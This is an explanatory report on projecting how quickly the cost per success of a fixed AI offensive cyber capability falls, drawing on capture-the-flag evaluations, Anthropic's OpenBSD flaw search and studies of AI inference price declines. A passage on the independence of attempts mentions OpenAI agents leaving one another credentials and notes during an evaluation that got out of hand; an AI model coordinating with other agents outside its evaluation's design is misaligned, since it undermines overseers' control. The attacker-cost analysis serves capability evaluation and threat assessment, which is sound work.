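# Projecting how fast a fixed offensive cyber capability becomes cheap, from trends in AI inference prices

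## What does it mean to project the price of a fixed cyber capability?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now carry out computer attacks from start to finish in test environments, and whoever runs them pays for the computing each attempt uses. A fixed cyber capability is a specific attack task performed at a specific success rate, both of which stay the same as the models change. Projecting its price means estimating what the task will cost at a later date, based on what it costs now and how quickly AI has been getting cheaper. The projection covers a task that some model can already do, and does not predict what stronger models may be able to do.

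### How an agent attempts a task

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot attack anything on its own. Evaluators therefore place it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. At each turn of the loop, the model reads the task and the history so far and writes a command. The scaffold runs the command in a sealed environment and adds the output to the history. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds, gives up, or reaches a limit the evaluators have set on turns, time, money or text.

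Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges. In those used by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A program can then check whether the flag is correct. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on 39 such challenges, giving them a command line, Python and three guesses at each flag. Cyber ranges are larger tests that simulate a whole network and require the agent to link many steps together. The corporate network described in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* has 32 steps.

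Providers charge by the token, which is a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens of input (what the model reads) and $25 per million tokens of output (what it writes). Rereading text that the provider has stored from an earlier turn costs only $0.50 per million tokens. This discount matters a great deal for agents because the model rereads the history at every turn. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 50 turns uses 5 million tokens of input, which cost $25 at the standard rate and $2.50 at the stored rate. For the later Opus 5.5, Anthropic cut the stored rate from a tenth of the input price to a twentieth, so an agent's bill can fall by a larger percentage than the standard price per token.

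Evaluators usually cap an attempt with a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the agent may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports caps of 50 million tokens for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for a cyber range, counting input, output and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the average attempt costs about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

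### Cost per success

Most attempts at a hard task fail, and someone has to pay for the failures too. The useful figure is therefore the cost per success:

**cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ success rate**

If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, then N attempts cost N × C and produce N × R successes on average, so the cost per success is C / R. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which C also includes any extra charges, such as fees for outside services. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyber tasks, estimates the same quantity from results by dividing total spending on all attempts by the number of successes.

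A capability can be cheap even when the success rate is low. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In another, which involved moving through a network, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The successful attempts averaged only $2.87 and $7.15, because an agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing one often continues until it hits its limit. Counting only successful attempts would therefore understate the cost per success in the second challenge by a factor of more than 100.

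The formula gives an average cost, and a particular attacker may pay much more or less. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who pays for 100 attempts has a 37% chance of failing every time. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs about 300 attempts, which cost three times as much.

The success rate also depends on the token budget. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, cost per success first falls, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the small budget and about 167 million at the large one. The budget with the highest success rate therefore need not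 have the lowest cost per success, and a cost figure is hard to interpret without the budget.

The formula rests on two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The blogger lucavauda argues in *Failure got cheap* that this is wrong for real attacks, for two reasons. Agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left one another credentials and notes during an evaluation that got out of hand. An attack is also a chain of steps, and if the agent has no chance of passing one of them, retrying won't help. Evaluators can prevent sharing by starting every attempt afresh. An impassable step is harder to deal with because an average success rate can hide it. A 10% success rate over ten tasks may mean that the agent has a one-in-ten chance at each, or that it always solves one and never solves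 the other nine. In the second case, the formula doesn't give a sensible price for any of the ten. Irregular points out that on live targets, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders and close the path to later attempts.

The other assumption is that someone can tell when an attempt has succeeded. A captured flag confirms success at almost no cost, as does a tool that detects illegal memory use by a program. Where no such signal exists, a person has to check every claimed success, including the false ones, and the cost of checking belongs in the numerator.

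A success rate of zero makes the cost per success infinite, which Erol and colleagues treat as the proper sign that a model cannot do the task. On cyber tasks, however, a model can also score zero because it refuses to try. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. They attribute the refusals to the provider's policy filter rather than a lack of ability. The cost per success was infinite for users subject to that filter, but we can't infer from this what the same model would cost without it.

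### The search for flaws in OpenBSD

A search that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in April 2026 shows how much the cost of an attempt can differ from the cost of a success. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Claude Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They gave each agent the source code in a container cut off from the internet and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they pointed different agents at different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw. A final agent then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

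The search cost under $20,000 in total for about 1,000 runs. Its most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, and it also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

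The $50 figure is accurate but easy to misuse. It is what the discovery would have cost someone who already knew which run to pay for. Everyone else has to pay for the other runs too. The search cost less than $20 per run, some hundreds of dollars per finding of any kind, and just under $20,000 per flaw as serious as the best one. Which of these is the cost per success depends on what the searcher would have counted as a success before starting.

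Even the $20,000 is a loose estimate, because it rests on a single success. The agents started from different files, so the runs were not independent and equally likely to succeed. If they had been, one success in 1,000 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. At $20 a run, that is roughly $3,600 to $790,000 per success. The total also appears to cover only the runs, not the professional reviewers Anthropic pays to validate serious findings before it reports them.

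A project under Anthropic's fellowship programme shows the same gap on a different kind of target. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent once, in simulation, against each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A run cost $1.22 on average. The agent found two vulnerable contracts, at an average cost of $1,738 each. Much of the money went on contracts that may have had no profitable flaw. The success rate depends on the targets as well as the agent, so an attacker who chose targets better would pay less for each vulnerable contract found, without any change in AI.

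Neither search is a good way to track prices over time. Once the developers have repaired a flaw, nobody can pay to discover it again, and the next search faces different code. The fixed tasks in a projection therefore mostly come from test suites, which evaluators can rerun unchanged on each new model.

### Token price, task cost and frontier cost

When people say AI is "getting cheaper" or "getting more expensive", they often conflate three quantities. The price of a token is what the provider charges for a unit of text. The cost of a fixed task is the cost per success on one task that does not change. Frontier cost is the cost of running the strongest current model on the hardest task it can do, and that task changes whenever models improve. In an invented example, the price of a token and the cost of a fixed task fall while frontier cost rises.

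| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Fixed task: tokens per attempt | 5 million | 4 million |
| Fixed task: success rate | 25% | 50% |
| **Fixed task: cost per success** | **$200** | **$40** |
| Hardest feasible task: tokens per attempt | 5 million (the same task) | 100 million (a new task) |
| Hardest feasible task: success rate | 25% | 25% |
| **Frontier cost per success** | **$200** | **$2,000** |

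The token price halves, but the cost of the fixed task falls to a fifth, because the newer model also needs fewer tokens and succeeds twice as often. A projection from token prices alone would give $100 in the second year, two and a half times the true cost. Frontier cost rises tenfold over the same period because the best model can now do a much longer task.

Measurements support the rise in the last row. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. A task that takes a person one minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long task needs billions. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering. Still, the trend explains how spending on AI agents can reach a record high in the same month that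 last year's tasks reach their lowest price.

The newest model is not always the cheapest way to do an old task. In one of the suites in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. A projection should therefore follow the cheapest model that can do the task at each date. Erol and colleagues track this minimum and call it the "frontier cost-of-pass", which is different from frontier cost as used here. The minimum cannot rise when new models arrive, as long as the old ones stay on sale at the same price.

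### Why evaluators want a projection

A cost per success reflects prices on the day of the test, but decisions based on it last longer, since a developer may offer a model for years and defenders need time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. Irregular cautions that a challenge that costs $500 today "might cost $50 in a year", and suggests that evaluators rerun their tests regularly or publish token counts alongside dollar figures. The tenfold fall is only an illustration, but AISI also notes that prohibitively expensive abilities may become affordable as token prices fall.

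These decisions often depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards must apply. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as "High" in cybersecurity and describes the corresponding safeguards.

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 per success in a test, and the evaluators judge this too expensive for the criminals they have in mind. If the price falls by a factor of 10 each year, the same attack costs $50 after two years. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, the attack costs about $560. After two years, the evaluators might still accept their original judgement if the price fell at the slower rate, but they would be foolish to if it fell at the faster one. They cannot tell from the original test which rate applies.

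## How fast has the price of a given level of AI performance fallen?

The evaluators in that example needed to know whether the price would fall by a factor of 10 or 3 each year, and they could have found published estimates to support either. Estimates of the annual decline range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900. Some of that spread comes from thin data, but most of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

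Nearly all of them start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to each new model. A score on the benchmark stands for a level of performance. The researchers note what that score cost at one date, what it cost at a later one, and how much time passed in between:

**annual decline factor = (earlier price ÷ later price)^(1 ÷ years between them)**

If a price falls from $100 to $1 in two years, it has fallen 100-fold. This is equivalent to falling tenfold each year, so the annual decline factor is 10.

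### Early estimates from token prices

In 2024 Guido Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm a16z, estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. He tracked the price of a million tokens from models with a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. At a low score, the price had dropped 1,000-fold in three years. At a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price had dropped 62-fold since then. Appenzeller admitted that the method was "far from perfect", partly because developers can train a model on the exam itself.

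A similar calculation can give a rate twice as high. According to a figure from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 20-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting point. In price data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the same $0.07 model was the cheapest in October 2024 to match either GPT-3's score on MMLU or GPT-3.5's higher score. But the GPT-3 series starts at $60 in November 2021, which gives a fall of about 10-fold a year, while the GPT-3.5 series starts at $20 a year later, which gives about 20-fold.

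Those data come from a March 2025 Epoch AI study of six benchmarks and about three years of prices. For each benchmark, the researchers used the scores of several well-known models as thresholds. They tracked the lowest price per token at which any model reached each threshold, and fitted a steady rate of decline to the successive lows. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

The top of that range, a 900-fold fall per year, appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, because the fitted prices in that series imply an annual factor of about 870. The series contains four models and covers seven months, in which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. The 900-fold figure extrapolates that pace to a full year, and no price in the data fell that much over any period. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest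 falls had all occurred in the most recent year and might not persist.

### One series worked by hand

The price series for matching GPT-4's score on the same science questions is a good example because it is longer, but still short enough to check. Each row shows a model that set a new low price for a score of at least 33%.

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
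| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell from $37.50 to $0.12 in 640 days (1.75 years), a factor of 312.5. On average, it fell by a factor of about 27 per year (312.5^(1 ÷ 1.75)).

Epoch AI reports a 40-fold fall per year for this series, which is also correct. The calculation above uses only the first and last prices, while Epoch AI fitted a line through all six on a logarithmic scale, where a steady percentage fall looks straight. The line starts at $53.03, above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. That is a fall of about 660-fold in the same 640 days, or roughly 41-fold a year. A fitted line depends less on any single price, but here it gives a steeper fall than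 the first and last prices alone.

The price also did not fall steadily. It dropped 12-fold in one week of early 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku. In the 14 months to 10 May 2024 it fell 288-fold, a rate of about 130-fold a year, but over the next seven months it fell by only 8%. Projecting the earlier rate forward from May would have given a December price of about $0.007, roughly one-seventeenth of the actual price.

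GPT-4's score of 33% is also an easy target, since the questions offer four answers and random guessing earns 25%. Small, cheap models soon passed it. A fast fall in price at this level doesn't show that scores near the top of the benchmark got cheaper at the same rate.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Token prices can fall while the cost of an answer rises. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question. A newer model costs $1 per million but uses 20,000 tokens because it reasons at length. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the answer now costs two cents instead of one.

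In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) avoid this problem by pricing the whole benchmark. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, including the reasoning it wrote before answering, by the lowest price per token any provider charged. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond; AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software.

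They then estimated this equation separately for each benchmark:

**log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε**

Here t is the date in years and ε is the error term. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given date. The coefficient of interest, β₂, is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, the annual decline factor is e^(−β₂), so a β₂ of −2 would mean that costs fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

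The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the logit, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Gundlach and colleagues use the logit because scores can't exceed 100% however much anyone spends, and because earlier research found that scores rise in roughly this pattern as computing increases.

Their main estimate excludes any model that costs more and scores lower than one already on the market, since a buyer who cares about cost would not choose it. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond and AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On SWE-bench Verified, the average was similar but much less certain, because they had only 21 prices from 19 models, compared with 138 prices from 93 models on GPQA Diamond. When they included every model, the declines were smaller by almost a factor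 of 2.

This measure falls at the same rate as cost per success. If two models answer the same share of questions correctly and one costs a tenth as much for the whole run, it also costs a tenth as much per correct answer.

Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score. The cost fell 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band and 31-fold a year in the highest. In the middle band, from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly instead of following a steady trend. Over the same period, the cost of running the strongest models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

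The choice of benchmark can affect the measured price decline as much as the choice of score. Gundlach and colleagues note that the cost-of-pass measured by Erol and colleagues fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, though both are sets of mathematics problems.

### The cheapest route to a score

In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of tasks over a longer period. Their headline result, according to Epoch AI, is that the cost fell 13-fold each year. They used five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists these as GPQA Diamond, AIME-style problems, the first three levels of the research-mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, chess puzzles, and puzzles based on an unnamed game.

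For each score and date, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach that score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the search as covering models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A buyer can therefore save money without changing models, by setting a capable model to reason less on easy questions. The 13-fold rate assumes a buyer who always takes the cheapest option.

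The average comes from a quarterly fall in cost of about 47%, which leaves 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original cost after a year. For comparison, Pplware reports that the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, and the price of computing by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001.

The rate varied by subject. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that prices fell 39% to 43% a quarter for the games and 50% to 52% for mathematics. Over a year, prices at those rates fall by a factor of about 7 to 9 for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. The rate also varied over time. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs on GPQA Diamond dropped quickly and then held steady for a while. On FrontierMath they barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in the middle of 2026.

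How recently a model had first reached a score made an even larger difference. The cost of a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost by a factor of about 75 and the second by a factor of less than 5. The pattern was clear on three of the five benchmarks. The pattern matters for cyber projections because evaluators usually measure the cost of an attack soon after a model first manages it. The price may then fall much faster than average for some months, but it would be a mistake to extend that rate over several years.

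One example in the report also shows how much a single pricing decision can change the result. Emberson and Roodman estimate that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions with 81.25% accuracy (75% of the way from guessing to a perfect score) for $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. However, OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The price per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.20 for input and from $6.00 to $1.20 for output, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*.

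The $0.0004 probably reflects the new price, since the report came out two months after the cut. If so, the same answer cost about $0.002 the day before the cut, and the price had fallen 145-fold since o3. The cut then raised the annual factor of decline overnight from about 28 to about 80, although the model gained no new capabilities. Buyers paid less, so the cut belongs in any measure of price. But the estimated rate of decline depends heavily on whether the period measured ends just before or just after a large cut.

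### An index for the whole market

Emberson and Roodman follow the best deal available, whereas a price index covers everything on sale. Zhu built a price index for AI models that write text and code, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The November 2026 version of Zhu's paper gives results for January 2025 to July 2026.

The simplest kind of index follows each model's own price from month to month. By this measure, prices fell by only 7% a year, because providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and usually release a better one at a similar price instead. If a provider replaces a $5 model with a far more capable $5 model, buyers get much more for their money, but the index does not change.

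Zhu's main index corrects for this by holding capability constant:

**log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + ε**

The coefficient β measures how much more providers charge for a more capable model. The month effects show how prices change from month to month at a given level of capability. The equation resembles that of Gundlach and colleagues, but Zhu measures the price of tokens, includes models that are poor value, and lets the price change by a different amount each month. Zhu also combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability measure, whereas Gundlach and colleagues analyse one benchmark at a time. Because the extra charge for capability shrank over the period, Zhu estimates the equation over successive 13-month windows and links the results.

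At constant capability, the price of AI use fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The log of the price fell by 0.51 a year, which gives an annual decline factor of about 1.67 (e^0.51). The average posted price rose slightly, so the entire decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. February and September 2025 together account for half of the decline. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September.

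The index rose by an estimated 5% or so from January to July 2026, but the data are compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so this is weak evidence that the decline had stopped. The archived prices for July also may not include OpenAI's price cut for Luna, which came at the end of the period.

The first version of the paper gave a faster fall, of 0.73 a year in logs, as its main result. Zhu now reports that figure only to show how much the choice of period matters, because the data for its last month, August 2026, came from live web pages, while the data for every earlier month came from archived ones. This change brought a different set of models into the data. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the typical price did not change.

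Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but this does not show that the price stayed the same. The token counts all came from July or August 2026, and Zhu also applied them to earlier months. The resulting estimates range from large falls to large rises. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13-fold rate.

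### Why the estimates disagree

After two years, a $1,000 task would cost about $360 if prices fell by a factor of 1.67 a year, but about $6 if they fell by a factor of 13 a year.

One reason for the gap is that an average over the market includes many models that a careful buyer would ignore. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, adding poor-value models nearly halved the estimated rate of price decline. The estimate also depends on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhu found that prices at constant capability fell about 7-fold in 2025 when every model counted equally, and about 21-fold when models were weighted by use. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that prices fell fastest among the most heavily used models.

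This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability and still found a slow decline. The lowest price per token fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median, and by a factor of 2.3 a year for models that would have ranked in the top quarter at that time. These figures seem to conflict directly with the 13-fold rate, which also follows the cheapest option.

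However, Zhu's figures are for the price per token, while Emberson and Roodman's are for the price per answer. Both could be right if the number of tokens needed for an answer had also fallen about six- to eightfold a year. Some of that fall may have happened, because buyers can now choose short reasoning for easy questions, but nobody has published month-by-month token counts for enough models to check. Counting tokens can also lower the estimated rate of decline. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 rates partly because newer reasoning models use more tokens.

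The rate of decline also depends on the difficulty of the level. In both task-based studies, the price fell fastest at levels that models had reached only recently. Often only one expensive model reaches such a level at first, so almost any competitor brings a large drop. Older levels already have many sellers, which leaves less room for a sudden fall. Zhu's lower threshold was not new, since 14 models already exceeded it at the start. An OECD index that Zhu cites for comparison also averages over a market with many older and weaker models. It fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold a year.

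The studies also cover different periods, which explains some of the remaining difference between their estimates. Epoch AI's 2025 study includes the first years of commercial language models, when prices had the furthest to fall. Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024 and Zhu starts later still, so both miss that period. Recent evidence is mixed on whether the decline is slowing. The flat index for 2026 is consistent with a slowdown, but the cost of a given FrontierMath score and the price of Luna both fell sharply in the middle of 2026.

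All of these studies use list prices, but large customers may negotiate discounts, and running agents costs less when the provider charges less for text it has stored. Buyers' costs have fallen faster than the estimates show if such discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Zhu points out that public data are not enough to tell which has happened.

Benchmark contamination is a more serious problem because it can make prices appear to fall faster than they do. It occurs when a model's training data include the test questions. A small, cheap model that has memorised the answers can match the score of a much more capable one. The data then show a large fall in the price of performance, even though memorising answers to science questions does not make the cheap model better at other tasks, such as breaking into a network.

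There are signs that contamination has affected the estimates. Randomised elements make a benchmark harder to memorise, and Tom's Hardware reports that in Epoch AI's 2026 data, costs fell faster on benchmarks without them. Zhu found that six of the ten benchmarks linking the scores of older and newer models in the index behaved differently for models from different years, as one would expect from contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, and the annual decline factor in one version of the index dropped from 2.4 to 1.5. Other differences between years could have caused the same pattern, so Zhu does not claim to have proved contamination. Still, a projection that relies on public benchmarks should allow for a true rate of decline somewhat below the measured one.

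### The rates in one unit

The table gives each estimate as an annual decline factor. The last column shows what a $100 purchase would cost a year later for the same performance.

| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Annual decline factor | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | 2021–2024 | Tokens, cheapest model at a given score | about 10 | $10 |
| Stanford AI Index | Nov. 2022–Oct. 2024 | Tokens, GPT-3.5's level | about 20 | $5 |
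| Epoch AI, 2025 | Nov. 2021–Feb. 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a given score | 9 to 900 | $11 to $0.11 |
| The same, GPT-4's science score | March 2023–Dec. 2024 | Tokens, cheapest model | 27 (first to last price) or 40 (fitted) | $3.70 or $2.50 |
| OECD index | March 2023–Jan. 2025 | Whole market | 2.4 | $41 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024–Nov. 2025 | Whole benchmark, good-value models | 5 to 10 | $20 to $10 |
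| The same, by score band | April 2024–Nov. 2025 | Whole benchmark, lowest and highest band | 1.7 and 31 | $59 and $3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2023–2026 | Answers, cheapest route to a given score | 13 | $8 |
| The same, by age of the level | 2023–2026 | Answers, newly reached and two years old | 75 and 4.7 | $1.30 and $21 |
| Zhu, main index | Jan. 2025–July 2026 | Tokens, whole market at constant capability | 1.67 | $60 |
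| Zhu, cheapest model | Jan. 2025–July 2026 | Tokens, above a fixed capability | 1.6 to 2.3 | $63 to $43 |
| Zhu, unchanged models | Jan. 2025–July 2026 | Tokens, each model's own price | 1.07 | $93 |
| Zhu, per task | April 2025–July 2026 | Completed tasks | no decline established | unknown |

An attacker who uses the cheapest model that works pays that model's price to complete a task, regardless of what other models cost. The estimates that most closely match this situation are the 5- to 10-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues and the 13-fold rate from Emberson and Roodman. Both hold performance fixed, track the better-value models and account for the number of tokens a model uses. A factor of 5 to 13 is therefore a reasonable starting range.

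The lower half of that range seems safer for periods longer than about a year. Contamination has probably inflated both estimates somewhat, and the price of a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older. Buyers also get the 13-fold rate only if they find and switch to each cheaper option immediately. Pplware notes that real users don't do this and so save less. But in the first months after a model reaches a new level, the price may fall even faster than the 13-fold rate.

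Most of the evidence behind this range comes from questions that a model can answer in a single response, whereas an agent carrying out an attack takes many turns and has to reread a long history. SWE-bench Verified is the closest to an agent's work in either study, and its estimate is based on only 21 prices.

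## Why has the price fallen, and can the fall continue?

The price has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Whether it keeps falling that fast over the next two years depends on what caused the fall, because some causes run out sooner than others. For instance, a provider can't halve its profit margin every year, but it may be able to keep buying better chips.

### What makes a solved task cheaper

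The price of a solved task is roughly the product of four quantities:

**price per success = tokens per success × active parameters × computing cost per parameter per token × markup**

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses to produce a given token. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important factor in the cost of running a model. The amount of arithmetic and the amount of data moved between memory and processor both grow in proportion to that number.

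Developers have two main ways to reduce that number. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate a large model's worked solutions. A mixture-of-experts design divides a model into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. A model of this kind with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token does about a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, but the saving in dollars is smaller because the provider still has to keep all 400 billion in memory.

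Newer models can also solve a task with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost 9-fold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, equivalent to about 5-fold a year.

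The computing cost per parameter depends on chips and on the software that runs them. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, so actual savings on a given workload can differ a lot.

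Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips. One technique is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, instead of producing each in turn. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that a better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient, and that rewriting the low-level code that runs on its chips helped cut serving costs by 20%.

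The last quantity is the markup, or the price divided by the provider's cost. OpenAI attributed its fivefold price cut for Luna in July 2026 to efficiency, but the two savings it quantified would lower costs only about 1.4-fold if they multiply. The rest must have come from savings OpenAI did not quantify, earlier gains it had not yet passed on, or a lower markup. Competition probably played a part. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. The blogger Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

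### How the causes multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributed between April 2024 and November 2025. They reasoned that anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. If so, the fall in open-weight prices reflects better technology, and if prices across all models fell faster, the difference reflects shrinking markups.

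On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among all good-value models and 4.6-fold among the open-weight ones. Dividing the first by the second leaves a factor of 1.16 for competition. The hardware factor is 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), based on an earlier estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 as the estimate for algorithms, which covers everything else on the technical side, including distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, shorter reasoning and better serving software.

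| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Competition | 1.16 | 2.5 |
| **All three multiplied** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

The total fall was twice as fast on AIME as on GPQA Diamond, and nearly all of the difference comes from competition. Without competition, the rates are almost identical, at 4.6 and 4.7. This matters for a projection because, as Gundlach and colleagues noted in their LessWrong post, competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, while technical progress could continue for longer.

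The threefold figure for algorithms is less certain than the close match suggests. Its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. It also depends on leaving out poor-value models. With every open-weight model included, the factor is 1.9 on AIME and only 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond result would mean that efficiency got slightly worse.

The hardware factor of 1.43 may be too low for those years. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If providers had run their models only on new chips, hardware would account for a factor of 1.9 and algorithms for about 2.4. They also ran older chips, so the true hardware factor probably lies between 1.43 and 1.9. The product of the two factors is the same either way, but a projection that uses 1.43 for future chips should allow for the possibility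 that some of the "algorithmic" progress came from an unusually good chip generation.

### Does each new capability cost more to use?

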